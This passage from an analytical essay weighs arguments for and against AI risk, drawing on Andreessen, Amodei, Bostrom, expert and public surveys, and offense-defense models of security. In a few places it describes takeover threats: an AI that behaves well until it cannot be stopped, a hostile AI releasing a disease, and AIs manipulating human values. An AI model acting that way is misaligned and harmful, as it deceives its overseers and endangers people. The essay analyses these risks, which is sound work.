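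Andreessen similarly says that fears about unemployment rest on the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. When machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things that somebody has to produce. People feared mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. The new spending keeps people employed as long as they can do some of the new jobs better or more cheaply than machines. If they can't, prices might fall nearly to zero, as Andreessen expects, but people without wages would still need another source of income.

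### The gains could be enormous if people manage the dangers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hoped in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI would bring huge advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. In 2026 he turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". MIRI asks its readers to imagine something very similar, so Amodei and MIRI mostly agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about what goals it will have.

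Amodei's argument depends on three premises: powerful AI will arrive, it will be able to speed up science and growth, and people will be able to overcome its dangers. To support the first, he points out that AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, while some of the best engineers he knows now let it do almost all their programming. He thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, but admits it could take much longer.

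The third premise is the hardest to defend. Amodei worries about AI turning against people, about terrorists or dictators using it, about mass unemployment, and about the shock of so much change at once. But he doesn't think misalignment is inevitable. In his view, MIRI's argument assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal relentlessly, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that a model picks up many humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and that later training mostly selects among them. This can still go badly wrong if, for example, a model learns from science fiction that AIs rebel, or decides that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else.

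This is useful evidence against the claim that training must produce an alien mind. But it comes from current models, and Pachocki warns that intensive training can weaken what models learn from human writing.

Amodei doesn't rely on the equilibrium view, because he doesn't expect the dangers to sort themselves out. He wants companies to take precautions voluntarily and governments to pass limited rules, with stronger ones if evidence of danger grows. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, but they may not. The large potential benefits make careful action more worthwhile but don't make it more likely, and they also give companies a reason to hurry. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and independent evaluation of AI models, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

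### Past alarms were wrong

Andreessen also argues that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each caused a moral panic, in which people convinced one another that it would destroy society or the world. He thinks the fear of AI is another. He concedes that many new technologies have done harm, including some enormously beneficial ones, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

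That concession weakens the argument more than Andreessen seems to notice. If every important technology causes a panic, whether or not it is dangerous, then a panic about AI isn't evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe.

An optimist has to explain why the earlier fears didn't come true. If the danger never existed, the optimist must show that AI is harmless too, which brings back the dispute about control. But people may have acted on the fear and prevented the harm, as Brown and Duguid pointed out. The optimist is then relying on the equilibrium view, and needs countermeasures against AI to arrive in time as well.

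Andreessen also questions the motives of people who warn about AI. He compares them to the supporters of Prohibition, who included Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers who stood to profit from a ban. He says many AI safety researchers are like the bootleggers because they are paid to be afraid. By the same standard, we should discount Andreessen's own optimism, because he invests in technology.

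### What has arrived so far

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than experts expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI had solved one by September 2026, about 14 years before that date. This is strong evidence that AI can add to human knowledge.

But the evidence that AI will bring what most people want, longer lives and more money, consists mainly of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what the same panel, LEAP, predicted about AI's benefits in June and July 2026. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate forecasting records. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people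 in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI improves slowly and 500,000 if it improves rapidly. Experts also expect rapid progress to raise annual growth in rich countries from about 2 percent to 5 percent by 2050, but to make little difference to growth in poorer ones.

Many forecasters doubted that new treatments from AI would do much to reduce deaths from these diseases in the near term. They blamed poverty and bad health systems for the deaths that remain. This is a problem for the argument that more intelligence brings more progress, since a better drug doesn't help a patient who can't reach a clinic. (Some forecasters replied that AI might reduce poverty too.)

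The forecasters expect even smaller gains in happiness. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and the median forecasts for 2040 are mostly between 5.5 and 5.6, no matter how fast AI improves.

The panel also estimated how much American chatbot users already value AI. The median expert thought that in 2026 the average user would want about $450 to give it up for a month, or $5,400 a year. Experiments in 2019 put the value of email at $8,414 a year and search engines at $17,530. The methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but the experts apparently think users still value AI less than email.

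### The cost of waiting

If AI could save lives, delaying it could lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how much risk that would justify. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease who will die fairly soon without it, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

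In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007). If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

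So by this measure, a launch with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would be an improvement. Few people would agree to it, because most don't value their lives by an average, which treats a small chance of living for more than a thousand years as equal to the near certainty of an ordinary lifetime. Bostrom's more detailed models partly account for this, for example by giving less weight to years in the distant future.

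The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The LEAP experts' forecast is closer to 20 years. Even if AI progress is rapid, they expect American life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100, 16 years more than now.

People can also launch later, when AI might be safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety research makes slow to moderate progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any. Under many of his assumptions, he favors developing AI capabilities quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. His preferred delays are under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

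About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion. Even if superintelligence would immediately prevent all of these deaths, which is a generous assumption, a one-year pause would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. By this rough estimate, someone who thinks a year of safety research would reduce that chance from 10 percent to 9 percent should want the pause.

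That calculation, like Bostrom's, counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately. In his earlier essay "Astronomical Waste," he argued instead that preventing extinction matters far more than faster progress, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. If future people count equally, even a small reduction in risk can justify a very long delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* explains this reasoning before rejecting it.

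In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström describes both Bostrom's paper and Amodei's essay as arguments for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The description fits Bostrom better than Amodei, who had asked for precautions and later for a slowdown. Häggström objects to the case for speed even from his own point of view as someone alive today, because at 58 he worries that AI could keep him from reaching 65.

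### How AI researchers weigh the best and worst outcomes

For the best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance to an "extremely good" outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5 percent to an "extremely bad" one, such as extinction.

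Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Many on both sides also saw a real chance of the opposite extreme. Almost half of those who leaned toward good outcomes gave an extremely bad one at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of those who leaned toward bad outcomes gave an extremely good one at least a 5 percent chance.

Critics said the questions encouraged this answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that too many of the questions took existential risk for granted. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that it had asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways and got a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. This consistency makes an accident of wording unlikely, but it doesn't fully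 address Dietterich's objection, since all four questions asked for the probability of a catastrophe.

A survey that let researchers name their own worries got very different results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses to a survey they emailed in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Deliberate malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by careless or improper use, misinformation and job losses. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, a separate category, although many people who fear extinction would give that answer.

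They also found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but a question about the single greatest worry doesn't measure how likely researchers think the other dangers are.

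### Newer forecasts

These surveys are old by the standards of AI. The newest comparable forecasts come from LEAP's survey on catastrophes, conducted in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table compares the median expert's forecasts from that survey and the one on benefits. In the "slow" future, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

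| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts expect both the benefits and the dangers to grow with faster progress. They estimate that the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. With today's population, that is an average of at least 66 million additional deaths. Saving 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 60 years to offset that, although longer lives and higher incomes would also count for a great deal. The experts don't predict doom, but their estimates don't clearly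 show that faster progress would be better.

Most experts and superforecasters are still optimistic about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts and 69.8 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. But most of the experts also thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

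An October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews found more worry. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5 percent expected good long-run effects, while 9.7 percent, or ten people, expected extremely bad ones. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

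### The public is gloomier

In a 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that a third saw a high risk of human extinction, while 34 percent saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. But 50 percent said AI was good for them personally.

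Americans' opinion of AI seems to be getting worse. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll, nearly four in ten American adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, most Americans worried that AI would harm people, but they also hoped for medical breakthroughs and wanted to stay ahead of China. They preferred to slow AI down, and few wanted to stop it.

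In Stanford University's 2026 report on AI, 73 percent of experts expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23 percent of American adults. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* points out that the expert figure dates from 2024. The gap may not mean that people who understand AI are less afraid of it. The experts were authors and presenters at AI conferences, so they had chosen careers in AI and had reasons to think well of it.

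### How much should anyone trust the numbers?

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before a Harvard University event about AI and extinction. The median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Large surveys can have a similar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed answers from only about 4 percent of the people they emailed, and the rest might have answered differently.

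The wording of a question can matter as much. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The questions are nearly the same, but the first group forecast a 50 percent chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. If wording can shift forecasts by 69 years, researchers probably don't have a precise view about extinction either. Some experts admit this. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. Three mathematics professors put it between 60 and 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

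*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least worried experts knew the least about them. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek the arguments out. If the second explanation is correct, the finding isn't evidence about who is right.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions, so their records so far give no reason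 to prefer either estimate.

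## How could a dangerous technology settle into a balance?

The equilibrium view needs an explanation of how a dangerous technology could become safe enough to live with, and the surveys and forecasts only measure how worried people are. People who find the view plausible have offered several explanations: danger makes defense worth paying for, attackers have things of their own to protect, defense can improve as both sides spend more, and richer societies can give up more for safety. Each works only under certain conditions.

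### Danger makes defense worth buying

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, compares worries about new weapons to the fear of "peak oil". From the 1970s to the early 2000s, many writers predicted that oil would run short and civilization would collapse. The price of oil reached a record in 2008, but civilization did not collapse. The forecasters had extended one trend and assumed nobody would respond to it.

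Suppose oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel. A plastics manufacturer who can replace a barrel with $150 worth of vegetable oil will switch, so the increase costs that manufacturer $50 a barrel rather than $100. The new price is the most a buyer has to pay, and buyers with good substitutes pay less.

Tabarrok thinks the same is true of attacks. When $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will defend the carrier if it can do so for less than $10 billion. In that case it loses only the price of the cheapest countermeasure that works, say $500 million. A more valuable target justifies a more expensive defense, which partly limits the damage from a new weapon. For example, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to kill an American president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

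This limits the average loss rather than the loss from each attack, and the limit can be high. If the carrier has only a 2 percent chance of coming under attack, the expected loss is $200 million. A navy that cares only about money won't spend $500 million to prevent that, so it will leave its ships exposed and occasionally lose one. It can survive the loss because it has other ships. The United States also survived its failures to protect presidents. After a gunman with a rifle killed John F. Kennedy in an open car in 1963, the country guarded later presidents better. Extinction would leave no later chance to do better, and spending more money can't help if no countermeasure exists.

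Fire safety is a balance of the kind Tabarrok describes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay on living with dangerous technologies, points out that people dealt with fire by developing new building materials, writing fire codes and setting up ways to detect and fight fires, rather than by making matches safe. In the United States this cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, or nearly 2 percent of the economy. People might one day protect themselves from engineered germs in a similar way. Space in a high-security biology laboratory costs roughly $1,000 per square foot, which is no more than a few times the price of property in San Francisco. A rich society could therefore secure all its buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough. That would be very expensive, but Tabarrok's argument holds as long as it costs less than the disasters.

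Defense also takes organization. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attacks usually take less planning and coordination than a thorough defense. For example, one person with ordinary software can make a fake video, but defenders have to spot subtle signs that it is fake, work together across many platforms, and keep adapting as the fakes improve. A country might therefore have the money for a good defense and still fail to build one.

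### Attackers also have something to protect

Tabarrok's earlier post, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), suggests that the balance is also stable because attackers are usually defenders too. Invaders have to hold the land they conquer, and hackers have to keep their own computers secure. If a new tool lets a gang of hackers break into any computer, the police and rival gangs can use it on the gang's computers. Easier attacks may therefore not make anyone more powerful, because everyone also becomes more vulnerable.

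Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, replied that this doesn't apply to Tabarrok's original case, a crazy person who wants to destroy the world with an AI-designed germ, because that person has nothing to defend. David Manheim, another commenter, added that if Tabarrok is right about why things were stable in the past, that is a reason to worry more about AI and biology.

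The worst weapons may also be more feasible than history suggests. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern noted that scientists don't seriously doubt that countries could build bombs of several gigatons, or "salted" bombs whose fallout would make much of the earth uninhabitable. Sane governments have no use for such weapons because they would have to live on the same planet afterward. But perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to consider them, so their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen if millions of people could make something comparable.

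A hostile AI would need computers and electricity, which people and other AIs could attack. But it couldn't catch a human disease, so it could release one without the danger to itself that restrains most human attackers, unless it still needed people to run its power stations. Wei Dai raised the subtler possibility that AIs or groups with permanently fixed values might set out to manipulate everyone else's values, and nobody could do the same to them.

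Nuclear deterrence depends on attackers fearing retaliation, and Tabarrok's second argument has much the same limit. It applies well to governments, companies and ordinary criminals, but poorly to anyone who doesn't mind losing everything or can't be attacked in the same way.

### Defense can gain as both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that the balance between attackers and defenders can shift greatly even if AI improves both by the same amount. Their clearest example is the search for software flaws, which an attacker can use to break into a system if the defender doesn't know about them.

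Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. A flaw is usable only if the attacker finds it (probability *q*) and the defender misses it (probability 1 − *q*). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws that only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one such flaw |
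|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | About 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | About 0.01 | 1% |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into finding software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both gives attackers more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, extra effort by both helps defenders, because they miss fewer and fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe think AI tools for finding flaws could plausibly help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

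The defender needs a very large improvement, though. If both sides go from finding 10 percent of flaws to finding 90 percent, the attacker still has nine usable flaws, the same as before. Even at 99 percent, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent. That may be acceptable if each flaw does limited damage. If a single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, both sides would have to find 99.99 percent of flaws before the attacker's chance of having a usable one fell to 1 percent.

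The example leaves out some things that matter. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, but Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender discovers it.

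Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, and they give four conditions that are together enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- Until then, the attacker can exploit the gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at one.

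France's Maginot Line met the first of these conditions but not the second. France fortified part of its eastern border, partly because a longer line would have cost too much, and in 1940 the Germans attacked through the gap along the Belgian border. Doubling the spending might have much more than doubled the protection.

Missile defense probably doesn't follow the pattern at all. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Then 4 percent of the missiles (0.2 × 0.2) get through, so an attack with 100 missiles scores four hits on average. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles and interceptors, the average rises to 40 hits. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might form such a wall, since they can hover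 and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

Whether biological weapons settle into a balance may depend on the type of defense. Vaccines alone would always leave gaps, because nobody can prepare one for every germ that somebody might design. Filtering the air in buildings works against many airborne germs at once, including unknown ones, and a society can count the buildings it has.

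Defenders would do much better if they had stronger AI than the attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why they might have it. The cost of training an AI to a given standard falls quickly as chips and methods improve. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. More people can therefore afford each ability every year, including dangerous ones. But the same improvements let the companies with the largest budgets train still better models, so those companies usually develop dangerous abilities first. They can then use their models to strengthen defenses before attackers catch up. In the software example, if the defender finds 99 percent of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds 10 percent, the attacker has on average only 100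 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1, usable flaws.

A company can lose that lead by publishing its model for anyone to download, and it can't take the model back. A lead also helps less in tasks where a better model makes little difference. Pilz and his co-authors warn that biotechnology and some other fields may favor attackers so heavily that even a superior model can't provide a defense. They want governments to identify such dangers early and restrict their spread, which amounts to giving up on a balance in those fields.

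### Richer societies can afford more safety

Good defenses against particular attacks may still leave some risk of an existential catastrophe every year. To see what that does to humanity's long-run chances, let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of such a catastrophe in the first year, *h*<sub>2</sub> the probability in the second year if people survive the first, and so on. The probability of surviving forever is then the product of every year's chance of survival:

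(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>3</sub>) × …

If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, humanity's chance of survival is 37 percent after a century and keeps shrinking toward zero. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent but falls a little each year, halving every 20 years, the chance of surviving forever is about 75 percent. So humanity can have a good chance of a very long future without ever eliminating the risk, as long as the risk keeps falling fast enough. Even a constant risk of one in a million per year would eventually end in catastrophe.

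*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason why the risk might fall. When people are poor, they badly need the goods that a dangerous technology provides, so they accept the danger. As they get richer, additional goods matter less to them and they have more to lose if civilization ends, so they sacrifice more for safety, perhaps by banning risky kinds of production or paying for pandemic detection. The risk rises at first and later falls. The paper calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have described for pollution.

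In their main model, the yearly risk is proportional to *A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, which also determines how much people could consume, and *x* is the fraction of this that they actually consume. The exponent α describes how quickly risk rises with technology, and β describes how strongly it falls when people consume a smaller fraction.

Lasting survival requires β to be larger than α. Here α measures how strongly danger rises with technology, and β measures how strongly it falls as people consume a smaller share of what they could. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles, the danger doubles. But if people keep their consumption the same, the share they consume halves, which divides the danger by four, so overall it falls by half. If β were no larger than α, the danger wouldn't fall even if people spent all their new wealth on safety.

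People must also be willing to make the sacrifice. Their willingness depends on a third number, γ, which describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. Each doubling of consumption divides that value by 2<sup>γ</sup>. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, which means that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economic research.

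In their simulation, the risk of a human-made catastrophe is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in roughly 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of never having one. This isn't a forecast, because some of the numbers were chosen to make the illustration clear.

The curve offers limited comfort because the risk falls slowly and safety becomes extremely expensive. With the numbers in the simulation, their formulas imply that the risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. Potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year in the long run, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8 percent. After a century at those rates, people who started out consuming everything they could would be consuming about 30 percent of what they could. That sacrifice is bearable, since they would still be more than twice as rich as at the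 start, but the world has not begun to make one on that scale. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates total effort, since it leaves out things like production that regulations prevent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that slower growth can make a catastrophe more likely. If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops developing stays exposed to them and never becomes rich enough to deal with them. In the 2025 version of their paper, the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive, and may be high.

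This argument concerns accelerating all technologies together, so it isn't a general case for faster AI. Faster progress in AI without faster progress in protection could raise the risk. The conclusion also depends on whether the danger comes from using existing AI or from training stronger AI, a distinction that Gan (2026) applies to AI companies in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. An AI in use poses some danger every month, so slow progress can mean more months of danger. Training a stronger AI is dangerous because nobody knows its properties yet, and each step forward carries that danger however long it takes. If nearly all the danger comes from such steps, taking them faster doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the effect of faster growth is uncertain in that case.

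Nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of AI safety research provides, although the whole argument depends on it. Gan gives an example with numbers based on forecasters' judgments. To keep the danger from the final AI below a limit close to 1 percent a month, safety research has to reduce it by a factor of 57, which means halving it about 5.8 times. A company that used all its computers for safety research would need at least 17 months to do this. It has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the company can delay another 12 before a rival catches up. If the research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need more than 34 months and would have to exceed the safety limit or miss the deadline.

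In the original 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable, no matter how much effort goes into preventing it, if the risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

### Who would pay for safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes a single planner who chooses the best policy for society, but they acknowledge that real policy may be far from the best. *The Economics of p(doom)* also notes that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from falling. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 paper, argued that this could happen because countries may spend heavily on dangerous technology when they fear conquest by a rival, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

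Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, listed several more obstacles in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Future generations have the most to gain from humanity's survival, but they can't pay or vote for it. Every country benefits when one country makes its laboratories safer, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. AI companies profit from making their systems more capable, while much of the benefit of making them safer goes to rivals and to people not yet born.

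For example, suppose a country with 1 percent of the world's population could take a safety measure that costs $20 billion and brings $1 trillion in benefits, shared equally among everyone in the world. The country's own share would be $10 billion. A selfish government would refuse, although the world would gain 50 times what the measure costs.

People alive today still have strong reasons to pay to reduce the existential risk from AI. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculates that spending over 8 percent of GDP a year on this is worthwhile even for people who give no weight to future generations. If that is roughly right, the main difficulty is getting countries and companies to agree on how to share the cost.

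Competition between companies can increase or reduce the risk from a technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In the model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average, but it can raise or lower the chance that its arrival is disastrous, depending on how much the companies already have. Rules that change what companies gain from speed and from safety can therefore lower the risk even if the technology stays the same.

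### The conditions for a balance

Together, these arguments suggest that a dangerous technology settles into a balance when five conditions hold:

1. An affordable defense exists. It has to cost less than the harm it prevents, and people have to be willing to live with it. In reply to Tabarrok, Chris Said pointed out that hundreds of engineered viruses might require hundreds of vaccines, which wouldn't appeal to many people. The worst case is what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nielsen thinks superintelligence is very likely to find some.
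2. The defense comes in time. A month's delay in repairing software may be harmless if attackers need a year to exploit a flaw, and disastrous if they need a day.
3. The first blow is survivable. A gamble can be excellent on average and still be a terrible habit. Someone who repeatedly takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of tripling their wealth and a 10 percent chance of losing everything has a 65 percent chance of ruin within ten bets.
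4. Faults are visible. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. The explosion revealed the mistake immediately. An AI that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped would reveal its makers' mistake too late.
5. Those who pay for safety benefit from it. Where they don't, somebody has to change their incentives, for example with laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause, or treaties that divide the cost among countries.

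## Did earlier dangerous technologies balance out, and what does that prove?

If those five conditions usually hold, history should contain many dangerous technologies that settled into a balance and few that didn't. Tabarrok has collected the best data supporting this. His theory that most attackers are also defenders is an attempt to explain three long-term trends.

The rate at which people die in war rose and fell sharply between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. No invention pushed it far outside the range already seen by 1650. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have never threatened a large share of the online economy. Somebody in 1975 might have expected constant disaster if told that any lone psychopath would one day carry more computing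 power than IBM had ever produced. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen, about a million-fold, without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

Tabarrok still expects AI to change the world enormously, but in ways that resemble the Industrial Revolution rather than small terrorist groups destroying whole countries. He thinks anyone who predicts otherwise needs a lot of evidence.

The genome figures are the weakest part of this case. Sequencing machines read DNA, whereas an attacker has to make a germ and spread it, so the cost of sequencing may not have been what prevented attacks. The computing figures are stronger evidence, but defenders had to pay for that stability. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which made it nearly five times as large. One commenter pointed out that the public knows little about what government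 hackers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

### War deaths are a poor measure of the balance

The death rate can stay flat even when the advantage shifts greatly between attackers and defenders. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, gave several examples of such shifts: castles protected defenders until cannons could break them, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, and tanks then helped attackers. The death rate also depends on how often leaders choose to fight and how well doctors treat the wounded. If weapons became deadlier while medicine improved, the rate might not change.

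Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, develops this criticism in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. The offense-defense balance is usually a relation between two particular states and a piece of territory, so there is no single worldwide balance to graph. Strong defenses can also raise the number of deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. That looks like a long-run gain for attackers, although better transport and government must explain part of it.

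A balance that eventually returns also doesn't help people who lost before it did. Another commenter credited better logistics with giving the Mongols a 60-year advantage, which ended too late for the people they had killed. O'Keefe argues that the case for pessimism about AI requires only one period in which an AI could defeat humanity and make the result permanent, even if offense doesn't keep gaining on defense forever.

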